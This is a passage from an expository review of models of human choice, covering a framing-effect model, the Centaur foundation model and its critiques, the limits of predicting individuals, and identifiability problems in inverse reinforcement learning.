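Mar and Liu work through the gain version of the disease problem. The network puts both programmes in the category "life", which scores 0.9998. Both have an expected value of 200 lives, and multiplying by the category score leaves both just under 200. The programmes tie at both levels, so the choice depends on risk sensitivity (RS). A person with an RS of −1 would take the gamble 27 per cent of the time.

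That calculation leaves out the noise. Because both noise parameters are below 1, the drawn values almost never tie, and each level favours the gamble about half the time by chance. If every comparison uses fresh draws, as the paper's pseudocode suggests, both levels favour the gamble a quarter of the time and they favour different options half the time. The probability of gambling is then 1/4 + *r*/2, which doesn't depend on need for cognition or numeracy. It is 38 per cent for an RS of −1 and can't go below 27 or above 73 per cent. Very noisy draws at both levels shift these figures by a few percentage points at most.

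The worked example doesn't cover the loss version. If the network also put both loss options in one category, the same calculation would apply, and a person with a given RS would gamble equally often in both frames. To produce the reversal, the network must score C and D differently, perhaps by putting "no one will die" in a more positive category. The framing effect would then come from the text classifier, which is the same for everyone.

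### How well it predicted

Both models matched 82 of 88 comparisons between a gain and a loss version. A prediction counted as a match if the gap it predicted between the frames did not differ significantly from the observed gap, which is an easy test to pass when a study is small. One comparison had 7 people in one frame and 13 in the other. A model would have passed there whether it predicted that the odds of gambling were four times higher in the loss frame or ten times higher in the gain frame.

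Mar and Liu also report a better score than the earlier model on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises a model by two points for each parameter. They count three parameters, but fitted them separately in each of about twenty groups of experiments. Counting them all would add more than 100 points to the penalty, which is more than their 35-point lead.

For the test on individuals, 121 university students answered 38 problems. Mar and Liu used five-fold cross-validation, so each fit drew on about 30 of a student's answers.

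| Method | Held-out choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Full model, best version | 63.19% |
| BERT, a language model from 2018 | 61.94% |
| Interval level only | 53.17% |
| Category level only | 51.86% |
| Random guessing | 49.87% |

The lead over BERT is about half a problem out of 38, and that is for the best of four versions of the model, which used different networks to read the text. On problems that mixed gain and loss wording, accuracy fell to 42.73 per cent, which is worse than chance. Language models have improved greatly since then, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

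In the table, neither level alone predicts much better than guessing. Accuracy rises by about ten points only when the model combines them and uses risk sensitivity to decide when they disagree. A much simpler rule might have done as well by predicting that each student will keep choosing whichever option, safe or risky, she chose more often before. Mar and Liu did not report a comparison with that rule.

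### Could 30 choices determine the parameters?

In at least 21 of the 38 problems, the two options have the same expected value, as in the disease problem. If the options also share a category, the answers carry almost no information about numeracy or need for cognition. Another six problems involve no chance, such as whether to buy a second theatre ticket after losing the first. Only about half a dozen have a clear difference in expected value that numeracy could help a person notice.

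One of these is a choice between a sure 30 dollars and an 80 per cent chance of 45, which is worth 36 on average. If both options fall in the same category, the probability of gambling is (*q* + *r*)/2, where *q* is the chance that the gamble comes out ahead at the interval level. Numeracy affects *q*, and risk sensitivity affects *r*. Applying the equations to five imaginary people gives these rates:

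| Need for cognition | Numeracy | Risk sensitivity | Gambles in the disease problem (gain version) | Gambles on the 45 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.5 | −1 | 38% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | −1 | 38% | 41% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | −1 | 38% | 40% |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | −1 | 38% | 52% |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | −2.9 | 28% | 41% |

The first two people have swapped values for numeracy and need for cognition, and they behave identically because the model multiplies the expected value by the category value, so noise in either has the same effect. We could distinguish these two people only with problems whose options fall in different categories. The third person is far less numerate than the first, but the difference changes her choices by only about one percentage point.

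High numeracy has a visible effect in the fourth row, but a strong dislike of risk can hide that effect on the 45-dollar question, as in the fifth. The disease problem would reveal that dislike, so the right mix of questions could in principle separate numeracy from risk sensitivity. But it would take far more questions of this kind than the handful each student answered, because reliably telling a rate of 41 per cent from one of 52 per cent takes well over a hundred choices.

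The fitting procedure also causes a problem for risk sensitivity. Mar and Liu choose the parameters that maximise the expected number of correct predictions, rather than trying to match how often a student gambles, as they would with a maximum likelihood fit. For any given noise parameters, the expected number of correct predictions is a straight-line function of *r*, so the best value is always at one end of its range. Suppose one student took the safe option in 16 of 30 disease-type problems and another took it in all 30. The procedure would push both towards an RS of −3, which makes the first look far more cautious than she is.

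Mar and Liu did not check the fitted numeracy against a test. Their questionnaire contains no numeracy questions, and their only outside measure is a country's average score in PISA, the international school assessment, which they used to group the published experiments. They also do not report a parameter recovery test.

There is also evidence that numeracy is more than an absence of noise. Under their equations, numeracy should make almost no difference when the options have equal expected values and share a category. Fitz, Stecuła and colleagues (2024), in *Objective numeracy exacerbates framing effects from decision-making under political risk*, gave American adults an eleven-question numeracy test and a problem of this kind about jobs. High scorers chose the sure option more often than low scorers when the problem described jobs saved, and the gamble more often when it described jobs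 lost.

The model predicted the students' choices with 63 per cent accuracy, so it picked up some regularity in them. We can't tell from the accuracy whether that regularity was numeracy, because swapping a student's values for numeracy and need for cognition would leave many of the predictions unchanged. A teacher who used the fitted numeracy to decide which students needed help with probability could therefore pick the wrong ones, even if the model predicted every student's choices equally well.

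## The view that predicting choices is enough

A supermarket deciding how much bread to bake needs a sales forecast, which is equally useful whether customers love bread or buy it out of habit. Researchers who hold that prediction is enough apply the same reasoning to most choice models. They think a parameter such as risk sensitivity matters only for the predictions it produces, so researchers should drop it if a more flexible model predicts better without it. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, draw a comparison with AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence without modelling how the protein folds. Biologists use it anyway, and a model of people could likewise be useful without describing how they make choices.

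### Prediction competitions

In 2010, Ido Erev and colleagues published the results of a tournament for models of risky choice. Teams fitted their models to people's choices on one set of gambles, then predicted what share of people would take the riskier option in a new set. Sifar and Srivastava (2022) report in *Over-precise Predictions Cannot Identify Good Choice Models* that a logistic regression won the competition for gambles with stated payoffs and probabilities. This statistical formula used the payoffs, the probabilities and the difference in expected value. Its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the actual shares in the new set, compared with 0.86 for cumulative prospect theory.

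Theory did better in the later tournaments. In 2017, Erev and colleagues presented BEAST, a model that combines an estimate of expected value with four psychological biases, and most later winners were minor variants of it. Other researchers then gave neural networks the features that BEAST had shown to be important. Joshua Peterson and colleagues (2021) trained networks on a very large set of gambles, and Sifar and Srivastava reported that the best such models had nearly half the error of prospect theory. All of these scores measure how well a model predicts the share of people who choose an option, which a model can do very well without being able to predict which people will choose it.

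### Centaur

Centaur is the best-known attempt to predict individual responses across many tasks. Binz, Akata and colleagues built it from Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and described it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They gathered 160 psychological experiments, with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices, and wrote out each participant's session as text. In one experiment, participants decided which trees to plant in two gardens. The transcript gives the instructions and then, for each tree, its leafiness and branchiness, the key the participant pressed and the points they received.

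Binz and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on these transcripts, which means that they continued its training on the new text. Only the participants' responses counted towards the training score. They left the original weights *W* of each layer unchanged and trained a small correction:

$$Y=XW+s\,XL_1L_2$$

Here *X* is the layer's input, *Y* is its output and *s* sets the size of the correction. *L*₁ has only eight columns and *L*₂ only eight rows, so in a layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs they would contain 128,000 numbers in total, compared with 64 million in *W*. Over the whole model, the added parameters came to 0.15 per cent of the original number.

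Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it by predicting the choices of the other 10 per cent. Before each prediction, the model received the transcript up to that point, including the new participant's earlier choices. The score was the average logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual response. The table converts these scores into typical probabilities (geometric means).

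| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, same experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task, new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | not tested |

Centaur beat specialised cognitive models from the psychological literature, including prospect theory for gambles, in all but one experiment. The other rows show its results on changed tasks. The training data included a learning game about spaceships that travel to planets in search of treasure, and the test replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Another test added a third option to a game that had only two in the training data. The training data contained no logical reasoning experiments, and on those Centaur still improved on Llama, but the probabilities it gave to people's choices stayed low.

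Binz and colleagues fitted the cognitive models with one set of parameters for everyone in the training data, then applied those parameters to each new participant. Psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately, and Namazova and colleagues note that the shared fit puts the models at a disadvantage. Centaur could adjust to a cautious participant after reading a few cautious choices, whereas prospect theory with fixed parameters could not. For the three-option game, the cognitive model's parameters came from a different experiment with two options, which helps explain why it did little better than guessing. The results therefore show that Centaur predicts better than models with shared parameters, but not whether it predicts better than models fitted to each individual.

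Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to look for a better theory. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, read the choices and proposed that people count the positive ratings and consult the best expert only to break a tie. This rule predicted worse than Centaur, so the researchers looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted well and the rule had not. In those cases, people had followed a better expert against the majority. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average:

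$$V=\sigma V_{\text{best expert}}+(1-\sigma)V_{\text{count}}$$

Suppose the best expert favours product A, the second and third favour B, and the fourth likes both. B wins the count by 3 to 2. The best-expert rule gives the ratings weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so A wins by 1.125 to 0.875. A person with a σ above 0.8 would lean towards A, and anyone with a lower σ would lean towards B.

The revised rule fitted the choices as well as Centaur did (its Akaike score was 71.7, against 72.5 for Centaur and 181.7 for the strict rule). The researchers had looked at some of these choices when revising the rule, so it still needs to be tested on new people. If it passes, there was no conflict between prediction and interpretable parameters in this experiment. Centaur's fit showed that the existing theories were missing something, and a model with two parameters could account for it.

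### What Centaur relies on

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) suspected that Centaur was exploiting statistical patterns in the responses without understanding the tasks. To test this, they took the four tasks on which it had done best and changed the text in three ways. In the first, they removed the instructions but kept the record of each trial. In the second, they kept only the sequence of keys the participant had pressed. In the third, they replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever else the text contained.

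Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four when it was given only the key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that it doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial cues, though they add that it always did best with the original text.

The result with the order to answer J is weaker evidence than the result with key presses alone. The transcript with the order still contained the choices of a participant who had never received it and often pressed other keys. A human forecaster who saw someone ignore a rule twenty times would also expect them to ignore it again. The text with key presses alone contains nothing about trees, gardens or points, so Centaur could only use habits such as repeating the last key or alternating between keys.

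*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* similarly reports that much of Centaur's advantage comes from the way each choice depends on earlier ones. Binz and colleagues' own checks support this. In two experiments, one on gambles and one on delayed payments, Centaur predicted each response without the earlier ones and did only about as well as the cognitive models.

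The Centaur team had not replied to questions about the critique when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* The article notes that Liu and Ding did not address Centaur's success with new participants. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that four tasks were too few to refute the broader programme, but enough to "shift the burden of proof".

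Someone who cares only about prediction could reply that habits are part of behaviour, so a model should use them. But a model that relies on habits can fail when it has to produce a whole sequence of choices by itself. Suppose a person chooses the left-hand option 55 times, notices that it has stopped giving rewards, and switches to the right-hand option for the next 45 trials. The rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of her last 99 choices correctly, but if it generated the sequence from her first choice, it would choose left all 100 times.

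Namazova and colleagues gave Centaur a game of this kind, in which one option gave a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, until the two swapped after trial 50. When the model's own choices replaced the human ones in the transcript, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. Llama without fine-tuning was worse at predicting single choices but switched more like people do. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data, participants work out a hidden sorting rule and notice when it changes. A specialised cognitive model beat Centaur on this test, both at predicting people's next choices and at simulating whole sessions.

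The evidence on simulation is mixed, however. Binz and colleagues ran Centaur by itself on a task in which people choose between an uncertain option and a better-known one. It scored 54.1 points on average, close to the human 52.8, and explored about as much as people did. But Namazova and colleagues found that in the same task Centaur did not reproduce the main human pattern, which is to explore more when more choices remain, so a similar average score does not establish similar behaviour.

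Small changes in wording can also reduce a model's accuracy. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as a Reflection of Human Cognition*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' ratings then matched people's significantly less well, though the size of the drop varied between models. Schröder and colleagues advise checking the match again for each new experiment.

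### A stranger's choice and a customer's next choice

Centaur's main test measures how well a model can predict the choices of a stranger from a familiar population doing a familiar task. An adviser or personal assistant instead has to predict one person's next choice from that person's history, so the model needs some representation of the individual.

Chen, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Represent Individual Differences for Choice Decision Making*, compared neural networks with a conventional model of choice. They had 1,205 people each make 64 choices between gambles, then trained the models on 80 per cent of the choices and tested them on the rest. One neural network learned a list of 200 numbers for each person from that person's choices. Other versions built the list from demographic data, or from a few words that participants had written about topics that interested them.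 The conventional model had four fitted parameters per person: a curvature for gains, another for losses, and separate weights for gambles that paid the participant and gambles that paid someone else.

| What the model knows about the person | Held-out choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing (network sees only the gambles) | 70.1% |
| 200 numbers learned from choices | 73.4% |
| Demographic data | 73.5% |
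| Four fitted parameters | 74.9% |
| Words about the person's interests | 75.7% |

The network with the written answers predicted best, by about half a gamble in 64. But when both methods used only a person's choices, the four parameters predicted better than the 200 numbers. This is not surprising, because each person supplied only about 51 choices for training, and a model that already assumes a curve for how people value money has less to learn from those choices.

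It is also unclear why the written answers helped the network predict choices. People who care about politics and history may gamble differently from people who care about sport. But the same participants appeared in the training and test data, and few of them wrote exactly the same words, so the network could have partly used the words to identify each person and match them to their choices in the training data. Testing the network on people who were not in the training data would separate the two explanations.

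*The AI interviewer* describes how Joon Sung Park and colleagues built more than 1,000 simulated respondents, each from an interview with a real person. The simulations reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, nearly as reliably as the people themselves did when they retook it two weeks later. This is a stricter test of individual prediction than Centaur's, but it concerns stated opinions, and people may already have revealed many of their answers in a long interview about their lives.

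Work published in 2026 focuses more on individuals and uses harder tests. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduces Psych-201, a dataset with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. It adds details such as age, nationality and questionnaire answers, most of which Centaur's training data lacked. According to the paper, the later training that turns a language model into a useful assistant makes its behaviour less like people's, so the most capable assistant is not necessarily the best predictor. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) addresses how to model one person across several tasks.

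*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) holds out whole studies, which is a harder test of prediction than holding out participants. Its data include 63 training studies and 15 test studies from management and psychology journals. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) uses Centaur's training data and warns that nobody has tested whether such models extrapolate to conditions with more extreme outcomes than any in those data.

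### How predictable people are

No model can predict every choice, because people are inconsistent. Sifar and Srivastava asked 58 people to choose between safer and riskier options, then repeated 30 of the problems at least a week later. They measured each person's consistency with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed rate of agreement with the rate expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

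The median kappa was 0.32. For someone who takes the riskier option half the time, chance agreement is 50 per cent, so this kappa means she repeats her choice only 66 per cent of the time.

A good predictor can match a person's choices somewhat more often than she repeats them herself. The woman who takes the sure 40 dollars 70 per cent of the time repeats her own choice only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a predictor that always picks the sure sum is right 70 per cent of the time. For someone who repeats 66 per cent of her choices, the highest possible accuracy is between 66 and 78 per cent. It is 78 per cent if she is equally inconsistent on every problem, and 66 per cent if she is certain about some problems and chooses at random on the rest.

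The 76 per cent that Chen and colleagues achieved, and even the 63 per cent of Mar and Liu's model, look less poor against this ceiling than against 100 per cent. The comparison is rough because the people and problems differed. On Sifar and Srivastava's data, the prospect theory and regression models had kappas of only 0.08 to 0.14, so there was still plenty of room to predict individuals better.

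Averages over many people are more predictable, because individual inconsistencies partly cancel out. The share of people who took each gamble correlated at 0.85 between the two occasions. Sifar and Srivastava treat this as a benchmark and suspect models that exceed it of fitting the quirks of one dataset. When they fitted the regression model to one occasion and tested it on the other, it correlated at 0.84 or 0.87, compared with 0.93 when they fitted and tested it on the same data. Their benchmark is a little too strict, because both occasions contain noise. A model that predicted the true share for every gamble would correlate at about 0.92 (the square root of 0.85) with the shares observed on either occasion.

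The ceiling on predictive accuracy also depends on what information the predictor has. Centaur exceeded the ceilings that Binz and colleagues had estimated for their gambling and delayed-payment experiments. This was possible because the estimates did not account for patterns across successive choices, which Centaur could use. A predictor that also had data on whether a person had slept badly or needed cash that day might do better still.

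### What an accurate forecast leaves out

Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Someone who wants only forecasts can accept that description. The view that prediction is enough faces a more serious problem when people use the forecasts to help someone.

Suppose an app correctly predicts that a customer will choose the loan with the lower monthly payment, even though it costs 2,000 dollars more in total. She may be short of cash each month and willing to pay for the relief, or she may not have noticed the total. The prediction is equally accurate in both cases, but if the app took out the loan for her, it would do what she wants in the first case and repeat her mistake in the second. More data on her choices would not help, since an impossibility theorem shows that even a person's complete policy (what she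 would choose in every situation) fits any reward function when paired with a suitable planner (a model of how she turns preferences into choices).

A defender of prediction could propose predicting what she would choose after seeing the total cost. This is a good reply, because researchers can test the prediction by showing people the total. But someone still has to decide that seeing the total improves her choice and that seeing an advertisement for the lender does not. Both may change what she picks, and a model could predict her choices equally well after either one.

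## The view that near-rational behaviour reveals the reward

A commuter drives around a steep hill every morning, though the road over it is three minutes faster. If she knows both roads and chooses sensibly, she must dislike the hill more than she dislikes losing three minutes. Inverse reinforcement learning makes this kind of inference from whole sequences of actions, assuming that people pursue what they want optimally or nearly so.

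People who hold this view accept that everyone makes mistakes but treat them as noise. A driver who misses a turning once a month still gets to work, and an analyst who observes enough trips can tell where she was heading. If they are right that mistakes are noise, the analyst can learn a reward function and use it to predict what she would do on roads she has never driven.

### From a reward to a policy and back

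To infer a reward from behaviour, an analyst must first be able to compute behaviour from a reward. Economists and computer scientists use a Markov decision process for this. It consists of states *s* (where the driver is), actions *a* (which way she turns), the probability *p(s′|s,a)* that action *a* takes her from state *s* to state *s′*, and a reward *r(s,a)*. A discount factor γ, unrelated to the γ of prospect theory, sets how much future rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 when it comes one step later and 0.81 two steps later.

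The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

An optimal person always takes the action with the highest *Q*, so *V(s)* is the largest *Q* available in state *s*.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning to machine learning in 2000 by running this calculation backwards. If the person is optimal, the action she takes in each state must have a *Q* at least as high as every alternative. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate this condition as a list of linear inequalities that the reward must satisfy. Many rewards satisfy them, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which anything she does is optimal. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which her policy beats the alternatives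 by the widest margin, but this rule is a convention and not evidence about her. Assuming perfect optimality also means that a single mistake can rule out her true reward.

### The maximum-entropy likelihood

Most later methods allow for noise by applying the softmax rule at every step:

$$V(s)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)},\qquad \pi(a|s)=e^{\beta[Q(s,a)-V(s)]}$$

Here π is the policy and β is choice consistency. The likelihood takes the same form as for single choices, but now runs over all trips *i* and steps *t*:

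$$L(\theta)=\prod_i\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_{it}|s_{it})$$

In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of features such as minutes, turns and metres climbed, and θ contains the weights. The best-fitting weights make the simulated drivers' average total for each feature match the real drivers'. If the simulated drivers climb too much, the computer increases the penalty for climbing and runs the simulation again.

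Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived the same rule from a different principle. They chose the least predictable policy (the one with the highest entropy) that reproduces the observed totals, because this choice requires the fewest assumptions beyond the data.

Economists had already arrived at this model. In 1987 John Rust used it to study when a bus company's maintenance manager replaced engines, in a field now called dynamic discrete choice. For each guess at the manager's preferences, Rust's algorithm solved the manager's whole planning problem, then adjusted the guess to fit the recorded decisions better. Rawat and Rust find the same two nested searches in inverse reinforcement learning. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the models from the two fields give identical policies for any reward when their scales match.

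Economists still attribute the noise to reasons the analyst can't see, whereas the maximum-entropy model gives a person a bonus for being unpredictable. Nobody can tell from a record of states and actions which account is right.

Another common model, Boltzmann rationality, applies the softmax to values that assume the person will make no mistakes later. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a train journey to illustrate how this differs from the maximum-entropy model. A traveller who allows for her own mistakes may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several connections, as the maximum-entropy model roughly predicts.

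### Route preferences from 110 million trips

Rawat and Rust give Google Maps as an example of the method at scale. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, fitted a reward model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. A reward suits this job better than a policy because a policy for reaching the airport doesn't help anyone reach the station. With a reward for each stretch of road, the app can compute a route between any two places.

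The researchers tested the model on trips from other days, counting a prediction as correct only if it matched the driver's entire route.

| Method | Car trips worldwide | Moped and scooter trips in selected cities |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 38.9% | 45.1% |
| Travel time plus hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | 44.8% |
| Learned reward | 49.6% | 55.6% |

The improvement of 16 to 24 per cent that Rawat and Rust quote is the relative gain in prediction over the hand-tuned penalties. It doesn't show that the fitted numbers are preferences. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model accounted for this by giving the gated stretch a large positive reward. The reward compensated for the error in the map and presumably didn't reflect any liking for that stretch. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge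 that some of their learned rewards will not reflect users' true preferences.

The study is also weak evidence about how drivers plan. The best-fitting version assumed that drivers weigh all routes over the next ten steps and then follow the single best route from there. It matched 50.3 per cent of car trips in the test cities, compared with 50.1 per cent for the maximum-entropy model.

### What one policy leaves open

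Even if the person is exactly as rational as the model assumes, her policy doesn't determine her reward. The simplest ambiguity is scale. Amin and Singh point out that multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change what an optimal person does. Under the softmax, doubling the rewards and halving β gives the same policy. Analysts usually fix β at 1, so they can't tell a person with strong desires who chooses carelessly from one with weak desires who chooses carefully.

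A more serious gap is potential shaping, which can change what a person seems to care about. Suppose a woman works in a building with a lobby and a roof garden, connected by a lift. At each step she can stay or take the lift, and her discount factor is 0.9. The table shows two rewards she might have.

| Action | She likes the garden | She likes going up |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the lobby | 0 | 0 |
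| Take the lift up | −0.1 | 8.9 |
| Stay in the garden | 1 | 0 |
| Take the lift down | 0 | −10 |

If she likes the garden, staying there for good is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Going up is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.9, and waiting one step first is worth 0.9 × 8.9 = 8.01, so she goes up at once and stays. If she likes going up, she gets 8.9 for the ride and would lose 10 by going down, so her best policy is still to go up at once and stay.

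Noisy choices don't show which of the two rewards she has either. Under both rewards, going up is worth 0.89 more than waiting, and staying in the garden is worth 1.99 more than leaving. If she is Boltzmann-rational with a β of 1, she goes up 71 per cent of the time and stays in the garden 88 per cent of the time under either reward.

Suppose the lift breaks, so that pressing the button leaves her in the lobby. If she likes the garden, she should stop pressing, because each attempt lowers her reward by 0.1 without getting her there. If she gets a reward of 8.9 for each attempt to go up, she should keep pressing forever. The analyst could not predict which she would do, even from a million observations of her using the working lift.

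The general formula adds a potential Φ to the reward, with one arbitrary number for each state:

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

In the example, Φ is 0 in the lobby and 10 in the garden. This adds 9 to her reward when she goes up, subtracts 1 for each step in the garden, and subtracts 10 when she leaves. For someone with a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted sum of these changes is exactly zero, so they don't affect her choices. When the lift is broken, she receives 9 every time she presses the button, and nothing is subtracted later.

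The loan would be harmless if she received it only on reaching the garden. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that Ng and colleagues had already shown that shaping of this kind preserves the best policy in every environment. But Skalse and Abate show that behaviour leaves more of the reward undetermined when the reward can depend on where an action leads. If the lift never failed while the analyst was watching, the data don't show what a failed trip is worth to her.

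Cao and colleagues prove that for the maximum-entropy model, shaping accounts for all the ambiguity once β and γ are known. The woman has four unknown rewards, but her policy has only two independent probabilities, one for each place, so two numbers remain free.

Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity doesn't affect how policies are ranked as long as the environment stays the same: all the rewards consistent with either noisy model put every possible policy in the same order. A perfectly rational person's behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much, so it usually doesn't determine the full ranking. Some noise therefore helps the analyst, provided that it follows the assumed rule.

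### Changing the environment

The broken lift suggests a remedy: watching the same person in more than one environment. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments determine the reward up to an added constant if they differ enough in where actions lead. In the example, breaking the lift is enough. She then has no chance of reaching the garden, so her tendency to press the button depends only on how she feels about pressing it. The analyst can then use the record of the working lift to work out how much she values the garden.

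The person must want the same things in both environments and know how each one works. If she keeps pressing the lift button because she thinks the lift is merely slow, the analyst will conclude that she enjoys pressing buttons. The environments must also differ substantially, or small sampling errors in her policy can cause large errors in the inferred reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives conditions for combining data from two or three environments.

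Amin and Singh let the experimenter choose the environments. In one of their mazes, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square *x*, sometimes passing through a square *y*. The analyst can't tell whether *y* has any value until the experimenter moves the walls. When *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4, the agent goes to *y*, which shows that *y* has value and limits how much more *x* can be worth than *y*.

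With complete control over where actions lead, an experimenter could determine the whole reward apart from its scale and an added constant. The experimenter would first find the best and worst states through pairwise choices, then ask the person to choose between each remaining state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. The odds at which she switches give the state's value. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. But the procedure assumes that she weighs probabilities correctly. If she overweights small ones, as prospect theory predicts, the calculated values will be wrong.

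Amin and Singh consider such complete control unrealistic, so they also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best method that used a single maze got at least one square's value wrong by more than 5 on average. Outside a laboratory, researchers usually have to wait for something like a road closure or a change in the law to alter people's options.

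### Fixing some rewards in advance

When analysts have only one environment, they can assume part of the reward. Economists usually fix the reward of one action in every state, a normalisation that Kang traces to work by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002. The policy then determines the remaining rewards, provided the discount factor and the person's beliefs are also known.

In the lift example, an analyst might reasonably assume that doing nothing is worth nothing and set both rewards for staying to zero. The only reward that then fits is the one in which she likes going up and doesn't care about the garden. If she actually likes the garden, the model still fits her behaviour perfectly but gives the wrong forecast when the lift breaks. Assigning zero reward to staying in the lobby and to going down would have recovered the right answer, but the analyst can't tell from her behaviour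 which normalisation is true.

Sometimes the situation suggests a believable normalisation. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serialised fiction, in which the researchers set the reward for quitting a story to zero, both at the time and afterwards. This is more plausible than the assumption about the garden, though the reward may not be zero for a reader who quits and misses the characters.

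Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state, not the action. Rawat and Rust report that Justin Fu and colleagues used this restriction to train a simulated four-legged robot, which learned to crawl after the researchers disabled two of its legs. A robot trained by an imitation method failed completely. But the proof that this approach recovers the reward also requires each action in a given state to have only one possible outcome, and many human rewards depend on the action. In the lift example, taking the lift up carries a penalty of 0.1, while staying in the lobby carries none.

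Some forecasts don't depend on the normalisation. Suppose the woman's employer pays her 1 for every step she stays in the lobby. Waiting there forever is then worth 10, more than the 8.9 from going up, whether she likes the garden or the ride. A known payment changes all the candidate rewards equally, unlike a broken lift, which changes where an action leads.

This may help explain why some structural forecasts succeed. Rawat and Rust cite work by Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin, who fitted a model to families in the control group of a Mexican school-subsidy experiment and accurately predicted how the subsidy changed the other families' behaviour. That is better evidence for this view than a close fit to past choices, because the families in the model's data had not experienced the subsidy.

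### Why the discount factor stays hidden

So far the analyst has known that the woman's discount factor is 0.9, but he can't confirm this from her policy. Suppose instead that she doesn't care about the future. If going up is worth 0.89 to her, staying in the garden is worth 1.99 and everything else is worth nothing, she still goes up 71 per cent of the time and stays in the garden 88 per cent of the time. The theorem by Cao and colleagues implies that some reward fits her policy at any discount factor below 1.

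A reward fitted at one discount factor can lead to bad advice at another. Suppose the loan is larger, with a potential of 30 in the garden. Going up now gives a reward of 26.9, each step in the garden gives −2 and going down gives −30. At a discount factor of 0.9, this reward still implies that she should go up and stay. At 0.95, the repeated penalties in the garden outweigh the reward for going up, so her best policy is to stay in the lobby, or to leave the garden if she is already there. This is bad advice if she simply likes the garden, because greater patience then makes it more attractive. Skalse and Abate prove that such reversals are possible for any change in the discount factor, however small, unless actions make no difference to what happens next. They also find that assuming a slightly wrong discount factor during fitting can badly distort the reward.

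To identify the discount factor, the analyst needs situations that are equally rewarding now but have different futures. Suppose the woman reads a notice one morning that the lift will close tomorrow. If she believes it and today's trip is unchanged, any change in her behaviour must come from how much she cares about tomorrow. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord that restrictions on rewards can identify the discount factor if people's beliefs are correct. If she doesn't believe the notice, she will look more impatient than she is.

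A single discount factor may also be the wrong way to describe how people value delayed rewards. Skalse and Abate note extensive evidence that people discount hyperbolically, so a reward loses value quickly over the first few days of delay and more slowly after that. In a separate 2024 paper, they proved that when people don't discount exponentially, inverse reinforcement learning generally can't recover enough of the reward to identify the best policy.

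For example, suppose a reward *t* days away counts for 1/(1 + *t*) of its size. Every evening, a student can watch television for a reward of 10 or work on an essay for a reward that arrives the next day. Whether the essay is worth 15 or 10.5, she watches television, because the delay halves its value to 7.5 or 5.25. But when she plans an evening ten days ahead, television counts for only 10/11, or 0.91. An essay worth 15 counts for 15/12, or 1.25, so she would plan to write. An essay worth 10.5 counts for 10.5/12, or 0.88, so she would plan to watch television.

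An exponential discounter's plans match her behaviour, because delaying both options by ten days reduces their values by the same factor. The student's evenings look the same whichever plan she would make, so even a friend who knew exactly how she discounts couldn't tell from them whether she would want someone to hide the remote control.

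## The view that behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors

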